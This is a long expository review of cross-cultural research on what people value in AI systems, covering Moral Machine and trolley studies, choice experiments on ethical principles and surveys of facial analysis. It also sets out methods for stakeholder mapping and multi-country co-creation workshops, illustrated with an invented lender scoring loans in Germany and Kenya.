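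A more serious objection is that players couldn't say that a person's age or gender should not count. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group had to choose whom a car should kill, and 87.7 percent saved women over men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of both equally, and 97.9 percent did. Bigman and Gray pointed out that making players choose between black and white people might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want racist cars.

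Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), answered that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, though a car that treats everyone equally could just as accurately be said to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had run a second study in which the third option also mentioned killing, and support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 points lower on half the questions. Support was still 93 percent for gender and 85 percent for social status. On the question about lawbreaking, however, 53 percent now wanted the car to spare the law-abiding rather than treat everyone equally.

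The reply also reported new data from 585,531 people who, after playing, had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter. They could put a slider in the middle to treat both groups equally. For gender and fitness the middle was the most common position, but for age the answers clearly favoured the young. People contradicted their own choices only on social status, where they had saved high-status characters in the game but then asked for equal treatment on the slider. The software had set each slider's starting position from the player's earlier choices, which probably pulled the answers towards those choices. The pattern held among players who moved the slider in question, but their sliders had also started at positions based on their earlier choices.

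A car programmed to treat people equally also needs a more specific rule. If it is heading for a woman and could swerve and kill a man instead, it must still either stay on course or swerve. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) gave 102 people a third option that specified a rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Staying on course was the most popular rule. Overall, people chose the impartial option 90 percent of the time when the victims differed in gender, 74 percent when one was a doctor and the other homeless, but only 41 percent when one was a child and the other elderly.

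Support for treating people equally regardless of age was 77 percent when Bigman and Gray offered it in general terms, 61 percent when they mentioned killing, and 41 percent when Paulo and colleagues named a rule. The samples differed and the last was small, but the wording matters. The German ban matches people's stated preferences on gender, but their answers on age depend on how the question describes the alternative. None of these tests compared cultures. Bigman and Gray's main study covered two Western countries, and the reply pooled slider answers from around the world.

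The Moral Machine site also offered three older dilemmas, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81 percent would divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one worker. If the worker's body were needed to stop the trolley, 72 percent would still divert it, and 51 percent would push a large man into its path. People ranked the three acts in the same order in all 42 countries, but the share who accepted each act varied a lot, especially within Asia. The usual comparisons of the United States with China and Japan exaggerate the gap between East and West, because the United States was among the Western countries most willing to make the sacrifice, and China and Japan were among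 the least willing in the East.

The 2020 study links these differences to relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Where it is low, people can't easily replace friends they offend, so they may avoid opinions that make them seem untrustworthy. The correlation between relational mobility and willingness to divert the trolley was 0.67. Among Asian countries alone it was 0.95, but the reported confidence interval implies that this figure is based on only about six countries.

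Bago and colleagues (2022) gave similar dilemmas to people in 45 countries, which they grouped into the Moral Machine's three clusters. In every cluster, people found a sacrifice less acceptable if it required physical force. The researchers found no strong association between individualism and these judgements, which is another reason to be cautious about the Moral Machine's results on individualism.

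### Choosing between eleven principles

An experiment by Carroll and colleagues is closer to developers' ordinary decisions, which rarely include whom a machine should kill. The researchers asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems described by principles drawn from the eleven that Jobin and colleagues identified. Each participant imagined AI being used for diagnosis and treatment, for a bank loan application, or to teach a course, and then chose eleven times between two systems that each offered four principles picked at random. For example, a system with privacy promised secure user data, and one with solidarity promised respect for workers' rights.

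To analyse the choices, Carroll and colleagues used a logit model. It gives each principle a weight, and a system's score is the sum of the weights of the principles it offers. The difference between two scores determines how likely people are to choose one over the other:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here e is about 2.718. Two systems with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a system that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance. Solidarity has a weight of zero, and the other weights are measured against it. Across all participants, privacy had the largest weight (0.226), followed by justice and fairness (0.176) and transparency (0.155). Sustainability's weight (0.016) was not statistically different from solidarity's.

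Suppose two systems are identical except that one offers privacy and the other transparency. For Chinese participants the weights are 0.076 for privacy and 0.126 for transparency, a difference of −0.050, and the formula gives a 49 percent chance of choosing privacy. For Australians the weights are 0.372 and 0.216, a difference of 0.156, and the chance is 54 percent. Reporting only that Chinese participants prefer transparency and Australians prefer privacy would hide how small the gap between them is, at five percentage points. The Chinese preference is also about the size of its standard error, so it may not exist.

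Even if one system had the four most popular principles and the other the four least popular, the overall weights imply that only 64 percent of people would choose the first.

Chinese participants gave significantly less weight than the average to privacy and to non-maleficence, the principle of avoiding harm. Australians gave significantly more weight to both. Germans didn't differ significantly from the average on any principle, and Americans differed only on trust. Comparing four countries on eleven principles takes 44 comparisons, and about two of those would look significant by chance. The American result could easily be chance, but the Chinese results on privacy and non-maleficence are much stronger.

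The setting changed people's priorities too. Non-maleficence gained 0.150 in weight in medicine and lost 0.093 in banking, where fairness gained 0.114 and became the most important principle. Fairness, non-maleficence and transparency all lost weight in education. The difference of 0.243 in non-maleficence between medicine and banking is about three-quarters of the gap between Australia and China, the widest between any two countries on that principle. The effect of setting is also more trustworthy because the researchers assigned people to settings at random, whereas national differences may come from other differences between the samples.

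### Four groups of respondents

Carroll and colleagues also used latent class analysis to group people who made similar choices, regardless of country. Four groups fitted the data best. The last column of the table applies the formula to the same choice between privacy and transparency.

| Group | Share of participants | Largest weight | Chance of choosing privacy over transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
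| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy (1.57) | 76% |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Justice and fairness (0.59) | 46% |
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Responsibility (0.10) | 50% |
| Safety conscious | 8% | Non-maleficence (2.08) | 59% |

On one choice, the groups differ by as much as 30 points, while Chinese and Australian participants differ by five. Part of this contrast comes from the method, which looks for groups that differ, whereas the countries were set in advance. But all four groups probably exist in every country, in different proportions. The estimates imply that roughly 64 percent of Chinese participants and 35 percent of Australian participants were "ethically disengaged". Participants' attitudes to AI, and how much they thought they knew about it, did not predict their group.

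"Ethically disengaged" may be the wrong name for the largest group. Its members gave almost no extra weight to any principle except responsibility, which meant that developers would accept legal liability for malfunctions. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these people trust institutions to oversee AI and see no need to think about the details. But the experiment measures only how much more people want one principle than another. Every system on offer had four principles, so someone who considered all eleven essential would have no reason to prefer one system, and their weights would all be close to zero. Someone who clicked at random to collect the fee would also have weights close to zero. The experiment can't tell these three kinds of people apart, even though they want very different things from a developer.

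### Testing the estimates

The simplest check of the model is how well it predicts people's choices. Across 9,119 choices, the basic model gave the option people chose an average probability of 50.9 percent (a geometric mean calculated from the published fit statistics), compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Adding country and setting raised this to 51.6 percent, and the four groups raised it to 52.6 percent. A designer therefore can't use these weights to predict what a particular user wants, though the weights can still be accurate as averages. Low figures are common when people have only weak preferences.

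The national samples also differed in source and age. The Chinese participants came from one survey company and everyone else from another, so any difference in how the two panels answer will look like a difference between China and the West. American participants were 42 on average and Chinese participants 32.5, but age did not predict which group people belonged to, so it is a less likely explanation for the national differences than the panels are.

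Careless answers could also have lowered the Chinese weights. If Chinese participants had the same values as the others but more often clicked without reading, all their weights would shrink in the same proportion. Carroll and colleagues' statistical test can't rule this out, because it would detect either carelessness or a real difference in values. But the weights shrank unevenly, which points to a real difference. The Chinese weights for fairness and transparency were about four-fifths of the overall figures, while the weight for privacy was a third and the weight for non-maleficence about a quarter. Each Chinese weight has a standard error of about 0.03, however, so some of the unevenness could be chance.

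Translation may explain part of the gap on non-maleficence. The Chinese label, 无恶意, means "without malice", while the German one means "no harm". An AI system that misses a tumour, for example, does harm without malice.

Carroll and colleagues also tried a mixed logit model, which lets each person's weights vary around the average. With the best estimates, it must fit the data at least as well as the basic model, because the two are identical when that variation is zero. It fitted worse, with a log-likelihood of −6,227 compared with −6,151 (closer to zero is better). They concluded that the added complexity wasn't worth it, but more likely the software didn't find the best estimates or the model was set up incorrectly. The fit statistics list 11 parameters for both models, although the mixed one should need extra parameters for how much people vary. The worse fit is therefore no evidence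 that people within a country agree, and the four groups suggest that they don't.

The choice of participants also limits the conclusions. Carroll and colleagues advise developers of health systems for Western users that they can give less priority to sustainability and solidarity. But participants chose as users, for their own treatment, loan or course. Many of the people these two principles protect, such as the workers behind the system, might never use it, and the study did not ask these indirect stakeholders to choose.

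### Asking for reasons as well

Neither experiment asked people why they made their choices. *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI* (Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2024) went back to ratings but asked people to explain each one. It surveyed 4,468 people in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the United States about an invented company whose AI infers eight things from a portrait: age, gender, skin colour, whether the person wears glasses, emotional expression, beauty, intelligence and trustworthiness. Half the participants read that the company used these inferences to target advertising, and the other half read that it used them to select job applicants. Participants rated each inference from 1 (strongly agree that it is justifiable) to 7 (strongly disagree) and gave their reason in one or two sentences.

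Two researchers for each country coded samples of the answers and agreed on twelve kinds of reason. They then trained software to sort all 35,579 answers. The software made a fair number of mistakes, so small differences between countries mean little, but the overall pattern is clear.

| Country | Reasons in favour | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 53% | 43% |
| United States | 42% | 51% |
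| Argentina | 38% | 55% |
| Japan | 31% | 58% |

Age may account for some of this, since 52 percent of the Kenyan sample were under 35, compared with 21 percent of the Japanese sample. Attitudes also depend heavily on how AI is used. Japanese people are not wary of AI in general, since they were unusually comfortable with robot surgeons in the ISSP survey.

People in all four countries tended to reject inferences about intelligence and trustworthiness, with average ratings between 4.8 and 5.1. They mostly argued that a photo can't reveal these traits. They were divided on beauty, and many called it subjective. One participant objected that a verdict would reflect only "the programmers' view of beauty".

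Participants' reasons add the most information to the ratings for skin colour. Many thought that an AI could easily see it, and many said that it was irrelevant or that using it would be discriminatory. The average rating was 3.3 for advertising and 4.1 for hiring. These averages combine answers to two questions, whether the AI can make the inference and whether it should, so either figure alone looks like mild indifference. The average for glasses also rose, from 2.7 for advertising to 3.5 for hiring, although an AI sees glasses equally well in both settings. The reasons help to explain these increases. In every country, people called an inference irrelevant more often when a job was at stake. Participants in Argentina, Japan and the United States also mentioned harm more often for hiring, but Kenyans did not.

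Developers can also use the reasons to work out which changes could help. A more accurate system might satisfy someone who doubts that an AI can judge age from a photo. It would not satisfy the participant who wrote that skin colour "is not a factor for good work", because that objection applies even if the system is never wrong.

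## Mapping stakeholders across industries, roles and communities

When a company decides whom to ask for their reasons, it can miss the people its product could hurt most if it simply invites the same number from each country where it will use the product. Suppose a lender invites 20 adults at random from each of two countries to discuss an AI system that scores loan applications. If one adult in 20 has recently failed to get a loan, each group has a 36 percent chance of including no such person, even though both groups are fair national samples.

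People also weigh values differently depending on whether they build a system, buy it, work with it or live with its decisions. A stakeholder map lists who affects the system and whom it affects, what they want from it, and how much power they have over it.

### People who build AI and everyone else

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared three groups in the United States: 516 people from a sample matched to the census, 140 AI practitioners, and 607 crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks such as labelling data for AI models. These numbers exclude people who failed attention checks. Each person chose the five most important of 12 values. In the census-matched sample, 76 percent chose safety, and more than 60 percent chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance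 less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

Participants then rated seven of the values for particular systems, such as one that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay. Practitioners rated privacy, safety, accountability, fairness and transparency lower than the public did, by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations after adjustment for age, gender, politics and similar characteristics. Practitioners may be more sparing with high ratings, but they rated autonomy as highly as the public did, and such a habit couldn't affect the first task, in which everyone picked exactly five values.

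The make-up of the groups explains some of the differences. Women and black respondents rated most values higher, and their smaller numbers among practitioners explained about 15 percent of the practitioners' lower ratings. Practitioners were also twice as likely to describe themselves as liberal (52 percent versus 26 percent), which explained about 27 percent of the difference in how the groups viewed fairness. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so the political gap may reflect who used Twitter more than who builds AI. The survey gives little idea of people's reasoning, which is why *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) used interviews to study how people who build AI agents think through ethical dilemmas.

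The groups agreed more when two values conflicted. All three put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and most people put privacy ahead of performance. The public was almost evenly split between fairness and performance. Practitioners leaned towards fairness, but this was not statistically significant once the analysis controlled for politics and other characteristics.

The type of system affected ratings more than people's roles did. Ratings of fairness and accountability were about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower for film recommendations than for bank loans. People preferred fairness to performance in loans and advertising, but preferred performance in medical diagnosis and film recommendations. Still, the type of system, people's roles and their personal characteristics together explained only 7 to 15 percent of the variation in ratings. People who had experienced discrimination,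 for example, were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance. A job title, like a nationality, is a poor guide to one person's values. A team should therefore use roles to make sure it hears from people in different positions, not to guess what they will say.

Crowdworkers, whom companies may be tempted to use as a cheap substitute for the public, had similar top choices to the public but rated accountability and fairness lower. It is unclear how the two groups differed when weighing fairness against performance. Jakesch and colleagues write that crowdworkers were less inclined towards performance than the public, but their regression table implies the opposite.

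Experts and the public can also agree on a policy while judging the risks differently. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which American voters and AI experts both favoured regulation, but voters rated risks to society as a whole as more likely and more damaging than experts did.

### Professions and sectors in several countries

Jakesch and colleagues expected even sharper disagreement outside the West, but they surveyed only Americans. In *A cross-cultural examination of ethical issues in AI development*, Eryilmaz (2026) tried to compare both countries and professions by asking 127 people in 11 countries, from Norway to Türkiye, how far they agreed with twelve statements about AI. The respondents were recruited through national computing societies, and more than half were between 18 and 24.

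The largest difference between countries was on whether AI damages people's emotional experience. Country accounted for 12.5 percent of the variation in answers to this statement. The largest difference between professions, on whether the people responsible for an AI's actions are always reachable, accounted for 5.6 percent. Country seems to matter about twice as much as profession, but these percentages are partly a result of dividing few people into many groups. Even if the groups don't really differ, chance alone produces an average share of:

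(number of groups − 1) / (number of people − 1)

For 11 countries that is 10/126, or 7.9 percent, and for five professions it is 4/126, or 3.2 percent. The shares would have to reach about 14 and 7 percent to be statistically significant, and neither does. Eryilmaz reports significant differences on other statements, but the degrees of freedom in the published tests imply that the tests covered only two of the twelve answers for countries and four for professions. The study is therefore weak evidence about differences between countries or between professions.

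Most of the statements are also about what AI is like, not what people want from it. Software engineers agreed most that companies handle AI data fairly and legally, while data scientists and AI ethics specialists were the most doubtful. Both groups might care equally about fair treatment but have seen different things at work.

Differences between sectors are better established. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that people expect more personal benefit from AI in healthcare than in any other field. In many countries they expect much less benefit from AI in hiring and promotion, and people in Western countries and Japan are the most sceptical of this use. In finance and government, people doubt whether AI is credible and authentic. People also distinguish between uses of the same technology within one sector. Most Americans support government use of facial recognition in criminal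 investigations, but far fewer support using it to monitor protests. Participants invited to discuss "AI in government" would have to guess which use they were judging.

### Whom developers invite

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with what developers do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them companies, and found that 26 of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders as a way to share power over decisions. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one system each person was working on or had worked on. Only 11 percent gave a similar reason for involving stakeholders. The most common reason, given by 58 percent, was to understand stakeholders' needs.

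| Group | Said the system affected this group | Involved this group |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| General public | 28% | 4% |

At most one in seven of those who knew their system affected the public had involved the public. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group than practitioners who didn't. By contrast, 58 percent involved typical users. Developers, senior executives and lawyers usually decided whom to include. Most respondents came from a paid research panel, so the exact percentages may not hold for the industry, but the sample alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. These figures also don't show whether the people who took part had any influence.

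### Drawing the map

A team can draw a stakeholder map in six steps.

1. **Fix the system and its use.** "AI for lending" is too vague. "A score that automatically rejects applications for loans under €5,000" tells people what they are judging.
2. **List direct and indirect stakeholders.** Direct stakeholders build, buy or operate the system, or apply through it. Indirect stakeholders live with its effects without using it. The team should also note how it might help or harm each group.
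3. **Score each group's power, legitimacy and urgency.** The scores help predict whom managers will notice and whom they will overlook.
4. **Look for groups with high exposure and little power.** These groups should have guaranteed places, whatever their total score.
5. **Choose recruiters whom those groups trust.** People who have had trouble with a lender may ignore its emails but answer a debt adviser.
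6. **Record who is missing.** The team should write down why they are missing, what it tried, and which design decisions depend on their views.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Engagement Process* has a similar sequence. Teams describe the project, identify stakeholders, make a preliminary assessment of how it may affect them, and then analyse their salience, meaning how much attention each group should get.

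The three scores in step 3 come from a theory that the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood published in 1997. Power is the ability to make an organisation do something it would not otherwise do. Legitimacy is how far people see a claim as proper. Urgency depends on how much the claim matters to those making it and how badly a delay would hurt them. Mitchell, Agle and Wood argued that managers pay most attention to groups they see as having all three. They called groups with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power "dependent", because they need someone else to act for them.

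The theory explains whom managers notice, so a team that uses it to decide whom to invite may repeat the managers' oversights. Suppose the team scores each stakeholder from 0 to 3 on power, legitimacy and urgency. The lender's executives get 3, 3 and 1, a total of 7. A woman whose application the system wrongly rejects gets 0, 3 and 3, a total of 6. Her sister, whose number the lender's app copied from her phone, gets 0, 2 and 1, a total of 3. If the team invites the highest scorers, the executives come first and the sister probably never gets an invitation. The scores are more useful as a warning that managers will tend to overlook both women.

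Step 4 also works better if the team keeps exposure, or each person's risk of harm, separate from the number of people harmed. If the system wrongly rejected 600 of 2,000 recent immigrants and 3,000 of 100,000 long-term residents, it would harm five times as many residents. A team that counted only the people harmed would put residents first, even though an immigrant is ten times as likely to be wrongly rejected.

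Adding up scores can also hide serious harm to one group behind small benefits to others. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method that avoids this problem when EU-funded researchers assess AI's effects on people's rights. They rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. A mapping team could likewise record power and exposure in separate columns and never combine them.

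Recruiters need to be able to answer awkward questions. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *A framework for AI systems that truly serve the communities they affect* advises organisations to be open about past breaches of trust and limits on funding and possible changes to the product. If the lender has already decided to use automatic rejections, the debt adviser should know this before asking clients to give up an afternoon.

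### The Council of Europe's HUDERIA process

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, offers a more formal version of this procedure. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is voluntary guidance for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four parts: an analysis of the risks in context, a stakeholder engagement process, a detailed assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. The engagement process has five steps:

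1. **Stakeholder analysis.** The team identifies who may affect the system or feel its effects, and considers their interests, rights, vulnerabilities, advantages and salience. It should consider including people who are disproportionately at risk, people who are particularly vulnerable to harm, and people with very little influence over the system's design and use.
2. **Positionality reflection.** Team members consider how their own background, training and employer limit what they notice, and whose viewpoints they lack.
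3. **Engagement objectives.** The team decides why it is involving people and what it needs to learn.
4. **Engagement method.** The team chooses a method that suits the participants, taking into account time, money, isolation and access to technology.
5. **Implementation.** The team carries out the engagement and documents it.

Jakesch and colleagues' results suggest that the self-reflection in the second step has a practical use, because a team of practitioners that assumes everyone shares its priorities will probably underestimate how much the public cares about safety.

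Teams can use five criteria to choose a method. First, affected people should be able to take part meaningfully. Second, they should be able to do so without discrimination. Third, they should get the support they need, such as accessible materials and training. Fourth, the team should regularly share information that people can understand, and publish its findings. Fifth, a specific person or department should be responsible for following up.

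The guidance lets teams decide whether to involve stakeholders at all, and the earlier risk analysis informs how far affected people take part. This can be circular. If nobody on the team knows that a lending app copies borrowers' contacts, the analysis may rate the privacy risk as low, and the team may skip the conversations that would have revealed the copying. The guidance also lets teams change the order of the parts, so they can avoid this by talking to a few borrowers and debt advisers before the risk analysis.

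The detailed questions for judging salience were still unfinished when the guidance came out in April 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), the responsible committee discussed a draft of the engagement materials that month and sent it back for revision. Some members wanted more emphasis on people whom a system affects indirectly, a group that the practitioners in Kallina and colleagues' survey rarely involved.

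### An illustration: credit scoring in Germany and Kenya

The map below is an illustration based on an invented lender that uses one AI tool to score applications for small loans in Germany and Kenya. A real team would have to check every entry with people in both countries. In Germany, the tool relies mainly on credit histories and bank records. In Kenya, the lender offers loans through a phone app, and the tool uses mobile-money payments and the borrower's contact list. According to Rijo, organisations that use AI systems begin checks under the EU's AI Act on 2 December 2027. These checks would cover the German half of the business, but the lender should still include Kenyan borrowers in its map.

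| Stakeholders | Main interests | Exposure | Power | Recruitment route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's managers (both countries) | Fewer defaults, more good loans | Low | High | Invitation by job, from both offices |
| Developers at the supplier | Accurate scores, clear requirements | Low | High | The supplier, including junior staff |
| Branch staff (Germany) | Scores they can explain to customers | Medium | Some | Works council, which represents employees |
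| Recent immigrants (Germany) | A fair score without a German credit history | High | Little | Migrant advice centres, language schools |
| Market traders (Kenya) | Quick loans, a score that allows for uneven income | High | Little | Savings groups, market associations |
| Rejected applicants (both countries) | A reason, and a person to appeal to | High | Little | Debt advisers, consumer groups, local radio |
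| Borrowers' relatives and other contacts (Kenya) | Privacy, no calls about someone else's debt | High | None | Invitations that borrowers pass on, without the lender seeing names |
| Regulators (both countries) | Lawful lending, workable complaints | None | High | Formal letter |

If the workshops have 24 places, the lender could give four to each of the four groups with high exposure and little or no power, and two to each of the other groups. The first four groups would then have 16 places in total. They would probably have had almost none if the lender had invited people it already knew.

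The lender should also include some of the same roles in both countries. If it invites only managers from Germany and only market traders from Kenya, it can't tell whether they disagree because of their country or their role. It could instead compare rejected applicants from both countries. If those in Germany mostly want a written reason and those in Kenya mostly want to speak to someone, the difference may be cultural, though it could also reflect what the lender already provides in each country.

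A stakeholder map drawn in Germany and copied to Kenya would leave out the people in borrowers' phone contacts. A map drawn for Kenya may also miss people, for example, a trader who uses a phone registered in her husband's name. Her careful repayments improve his credit score and leave her with no record. She has never applied for a loan herself, so she won't appear among rejected applicants either. The team might learn about her only when a savings group reads the draft map and asks why she is missing. The team should then add her and record which decisions it made before it knew about her.

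### How maps go wrong

An organisation may speak for a community that never asked it to. Suppose the chair of a Kenyan market association tells the lender that traders don't mind sharing their contacts. He may be right, or he may be saying so because he earns a commission on each loan. The lender should ask how members chose him, when he last discussed this question with them and who disagreed. It could also ask the association to pass on invitations instead of sending a spokesman. The chair may pass them on to his friends, so the lender should use at least one other recruiter who doesn't depend on him.

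An organisation without a mandate can still be useful. The Council of Europe's committee admitted 34 organisations as observers in April 2026. They include the European Trade Union Confederation, which answers to its member unions, and campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch CH, which people affected by AI don't elect. A campaign group may know far more about credit scoring than most borrowers do, but the team should record its contribution as expertise, not as evidence of what borrowers want. Even close relatives can be poor spokespeople, like the Chinese families who kept a cancer diagnosis from patients who probably wanted to hear it.

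A research team can also mistake the views of a country's elite for those of the whole country. A workshop held in English on a weekday in Nairobi or Frankfurt will mostly attract educated professionals from the city. Bankers in the two cities may have more in common with each other than with a trader or a cleaner at home, so the team could find little difference between Kenya and Germany where a large one exists. The team can reduce both risks by paying participants, meeting where they live and working in their own languages. It should also report participants' education, income and location along with their nationality.

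The most extreme case is a workshop with one person from each country. Suppose 60 percent of Kenyans would accept a stricter score in return for more privacy, and 40 percent would not. A single Kenyan picked at random would have a 40 percent chance of expressing the minority view, and nobody else in the room would know it was the minority view. With five Kenyans picked at random, there is a 91 percent chance that both views would be present. Five people are far too few to estimate how common each view is, but their disagreement would probably stop the team from attributing one view to all Kenyans.

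Larger groups don't help if the people interpreting the answers already hold assumptions about national character. Eryilmaz's study averaged about 12 participants per country. It attributes Norwegians' greater concern about emotional harm partly to their high trust in transparent government, and Italians' and Austrians' lower concern partly to high trust in institutions. High trust can't explain the difference if it is used to account for both more concern and less. It would have been better to ask the Norwegians why they were worried.

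## Running co-creation workshops in several cultures

A co-creation workshop lets participants explain their answers to each other and then design something together. But groups in different countries can understand the task on the same worksheet differently, and an organiser who doesn't notice may report the resulting differences as differences in values.

### A diary before the workshop

People find it hard to name their values when asked directly. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) started instead from moments when an AI system had disappointed its users. They ran four workshops, one in person and three online, with 12 academics who used language models as research assistants. Each workshop had three participants and lasted about three hours.

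Two weeks before the workshop, participants received a digital diary in which to note any moment when the AI's response "didn't quite fit the situation", whether because of a plain error or a conflict with someone's values. For each one, they recorded what they had asked for and why, what went wrong, what they did about it and whether that worked. The workshop had seven steps, and the example of one participant, P7, shows how they connect.

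1. **Share.** Each participant describes two diary entries. P7 had asked ChatGPT how to protect research participants from distress. It objected that leaving out people in the middle of a mental health crisis meant avoiding certain experiences.
2. **Find the value.** Participants move from what happened to why it mattered and what was at stake. Facilitators explain what a value is but offer no ready-made list.
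3. **Choose a problem.** The group sorts its cases into clusters and picks one to work on.
4. **State a goal.** The group completes a sentence that begins "We want an LLM that lets us". P7's group wanted to work carefully and responsibly with vulnerable people.
5. **Pick images.** Each participant chooses two or three pictures that capture how working with such a system would feel. P7 compared it to herding goats, a few of which always wander off.
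6. **Find action words.** The group describes the pictures with words such as "guiding" or "questioning".
7. **Design controls.** Each participant sketches an interface from buttons, sliders and displays. P7's showed the assumptions about knowledge behind the model's answer.

The pictures are meant to keep participants from proposing only better prompts, and they help those who lack technical vocabulary. The last step was the hardest, and several designs stayed vague. Participants often struggled to get from an incident to a value and from a value to a design.

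Most diary entries described concrete breakdowns. For example, ChatGPT invented sources and called code fixes "bulletproof" when they didn't work. A participant who asked about movements against slavery got mostly American material. If she had been asked in a questionnaire whether the AI respected her values, she might not have thought of this example.

All the groups mentioned common scientific values, but they differed in what they added. One group wanted research to be sustainable as well as reliable and discussed how to trade the two off. Its members proposed a daily limit on use and a shared library of efficient prompts. Others wanted a map of the places an answer draws on, or a slider for weighing one value against another. P7's group treated walking away from the model as a legitimate response. A developer who studies only ratings of the model's answers would miss that response, because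 people who walk away leave no ratings.

Arzberger and colleagues recruited through their own academic networks, and with three people in a group, one person's interests can look like those of a whole discipline. They compared disciplines, not cultures. The diary may be the most useful part for work across cultures, because participants bring their own cases and nobody has to invent one that makes sense everywhere. But it relies on participants using the AI themselves. If a lender's AI rejects a Kenyan trader's loan application, she has no prompts to record, but she could keep a diary of the lender's messages and calls.

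### One protocol in Germany and Japan

For *(AI)ming For Harmony*, Chen, Seitz and colleagues (2026) ran five matched workshops on how an AI teammate should behave when colleagues quarrel, with 12 participants in Germany and 16 in Japan. Groups imagined a working day in 2035, invented a team and a conflict within it, designed an AI that could help, and wrote down their hopes and fears. They produced ten AI characters, four in Germany and six in Japan.

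One German group invented Tommy, an AI that rewrites angry messages before the recipient sees them. A Japanese group invented Anpanman, a visible assistant that reads the files in a dispute about data protection and explains the legal position. People in both countries might have said yes to a questionnaire asking whether AI should help to reduce misunderstandings at work, but the stories revealed the conditions they placed on that help. German participants feared that an AI that filtered or rewrote messages would damage relationships, and they wanted to know whom it served. Japanese participants worried more about an AI that stepped in at the wrong moment or had broad access to personal data.

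All five workshops had the same stages and worksheets, which the team translated and adapted. In trial sessions, people found it hard to picture an ordinary day in 2035, so the team added a fictional employee called Ann. All the authors led the first session together so they would run the later ones the same way.

The shared structure still worked differently in the two countries. German groups moved quickly into open discussion, sometimes with everyone talking at once, and drew on conflicts from their own lives. Japanese groups followed the instructions closely, described conflicts in general terms and often asked what a good result would look like. The facilitators assured them that many answers were acceptable and approached conflicts indirectly, through consequences and tensions, so that nobody had to begin with a personal story.

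Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the overall structure of the workshops the same and adapting the prompts, the facilitation and the norms of participation. An identical script makes comparison easier. If only the Japanese sessions included a prompt about privacy, for example, more talk of privacy in Japan would mean little. But an identical script can also give groups unequal chances to speak, as when one group spends half an hour guessing what the organisers want. A team should at least fix what it plans to compare, such as the dilemma and the final task, and record every local change so that readers can judge whether it produced the result.

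### Stories about the future

The German and Japanese groups used speculative design, in which people invent products or stories from a possible future to discuss what they want from it. Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2023) had earlier held such workshops with young designers in both countries, described in *Exploring the Reflective Space of AI Narratives Through Speculative Design in Japan and Germany*. They found hints that popular culture and government plans shaped the Japanese designers' ideas, while private companies played a large part in the German ones. The characters in Chen and colleagues' study fit this only partly. Japanese groups named their AIs after Doraemon and Hello Kitty, but German groups also drew on popular culture, choosing R2D2 and Jarvis.

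A longer workshop shows what people come up with when they choose the problem themselves. *Metaverse Perspectives from Japan* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2024) describes an 11-hour workshop held over two days with 16 people from the Tokyo area. Four groups each wrote a magazine article from the future about the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds. In one article, schoolchildren in a virtual community create an AI that represents their shared opinions, and adults debate whether it may stand for election. The group was responding to what Japanese people call "silver democracy", in which older voters dominate politics. In another article, technology ends a food crisis but local cuisines disappear. A standard questionnaire about fair AI probably wouldn't have offered fairness between generations as an answer, or asked about food.

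The researchers chose not to record the discussions, because recording can make people guarded. They analysed the articles and worksheets instead, so nobody can check later who proposed an idea or who objected to it. The participants were also unusually keen. They were unpaid, and 19 of the 35 people who registered dropped out or didn't turn up, some after a rise in Covid-19 cases moved most of the workshop online.

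### Concrete cases or abstract principles

The UN Development Programme's Accelerator Labs have discussed AI with officials, companies and citizens in many countries. *What do we learn when we listen to the Global Majority on AI?* (Boy, 2025) gathers what staff in 16 of these countries noticed. In Guinea, people with little digital experience spoke of "talking to robots" and feared not knowing who controlled them. Small shop owners in Ecuador found AI fairly irrelevant to their lives, and civil society groups in Paraguay often associated it with targeted advertising. If a survey asked all of them whether they trusted AI, their answers would be about different things. Boy concludes that conversations about AI should start from examples people know. The Labs used surveys, consultations and group discussions, and Boy calls the results "signals", not representative views.

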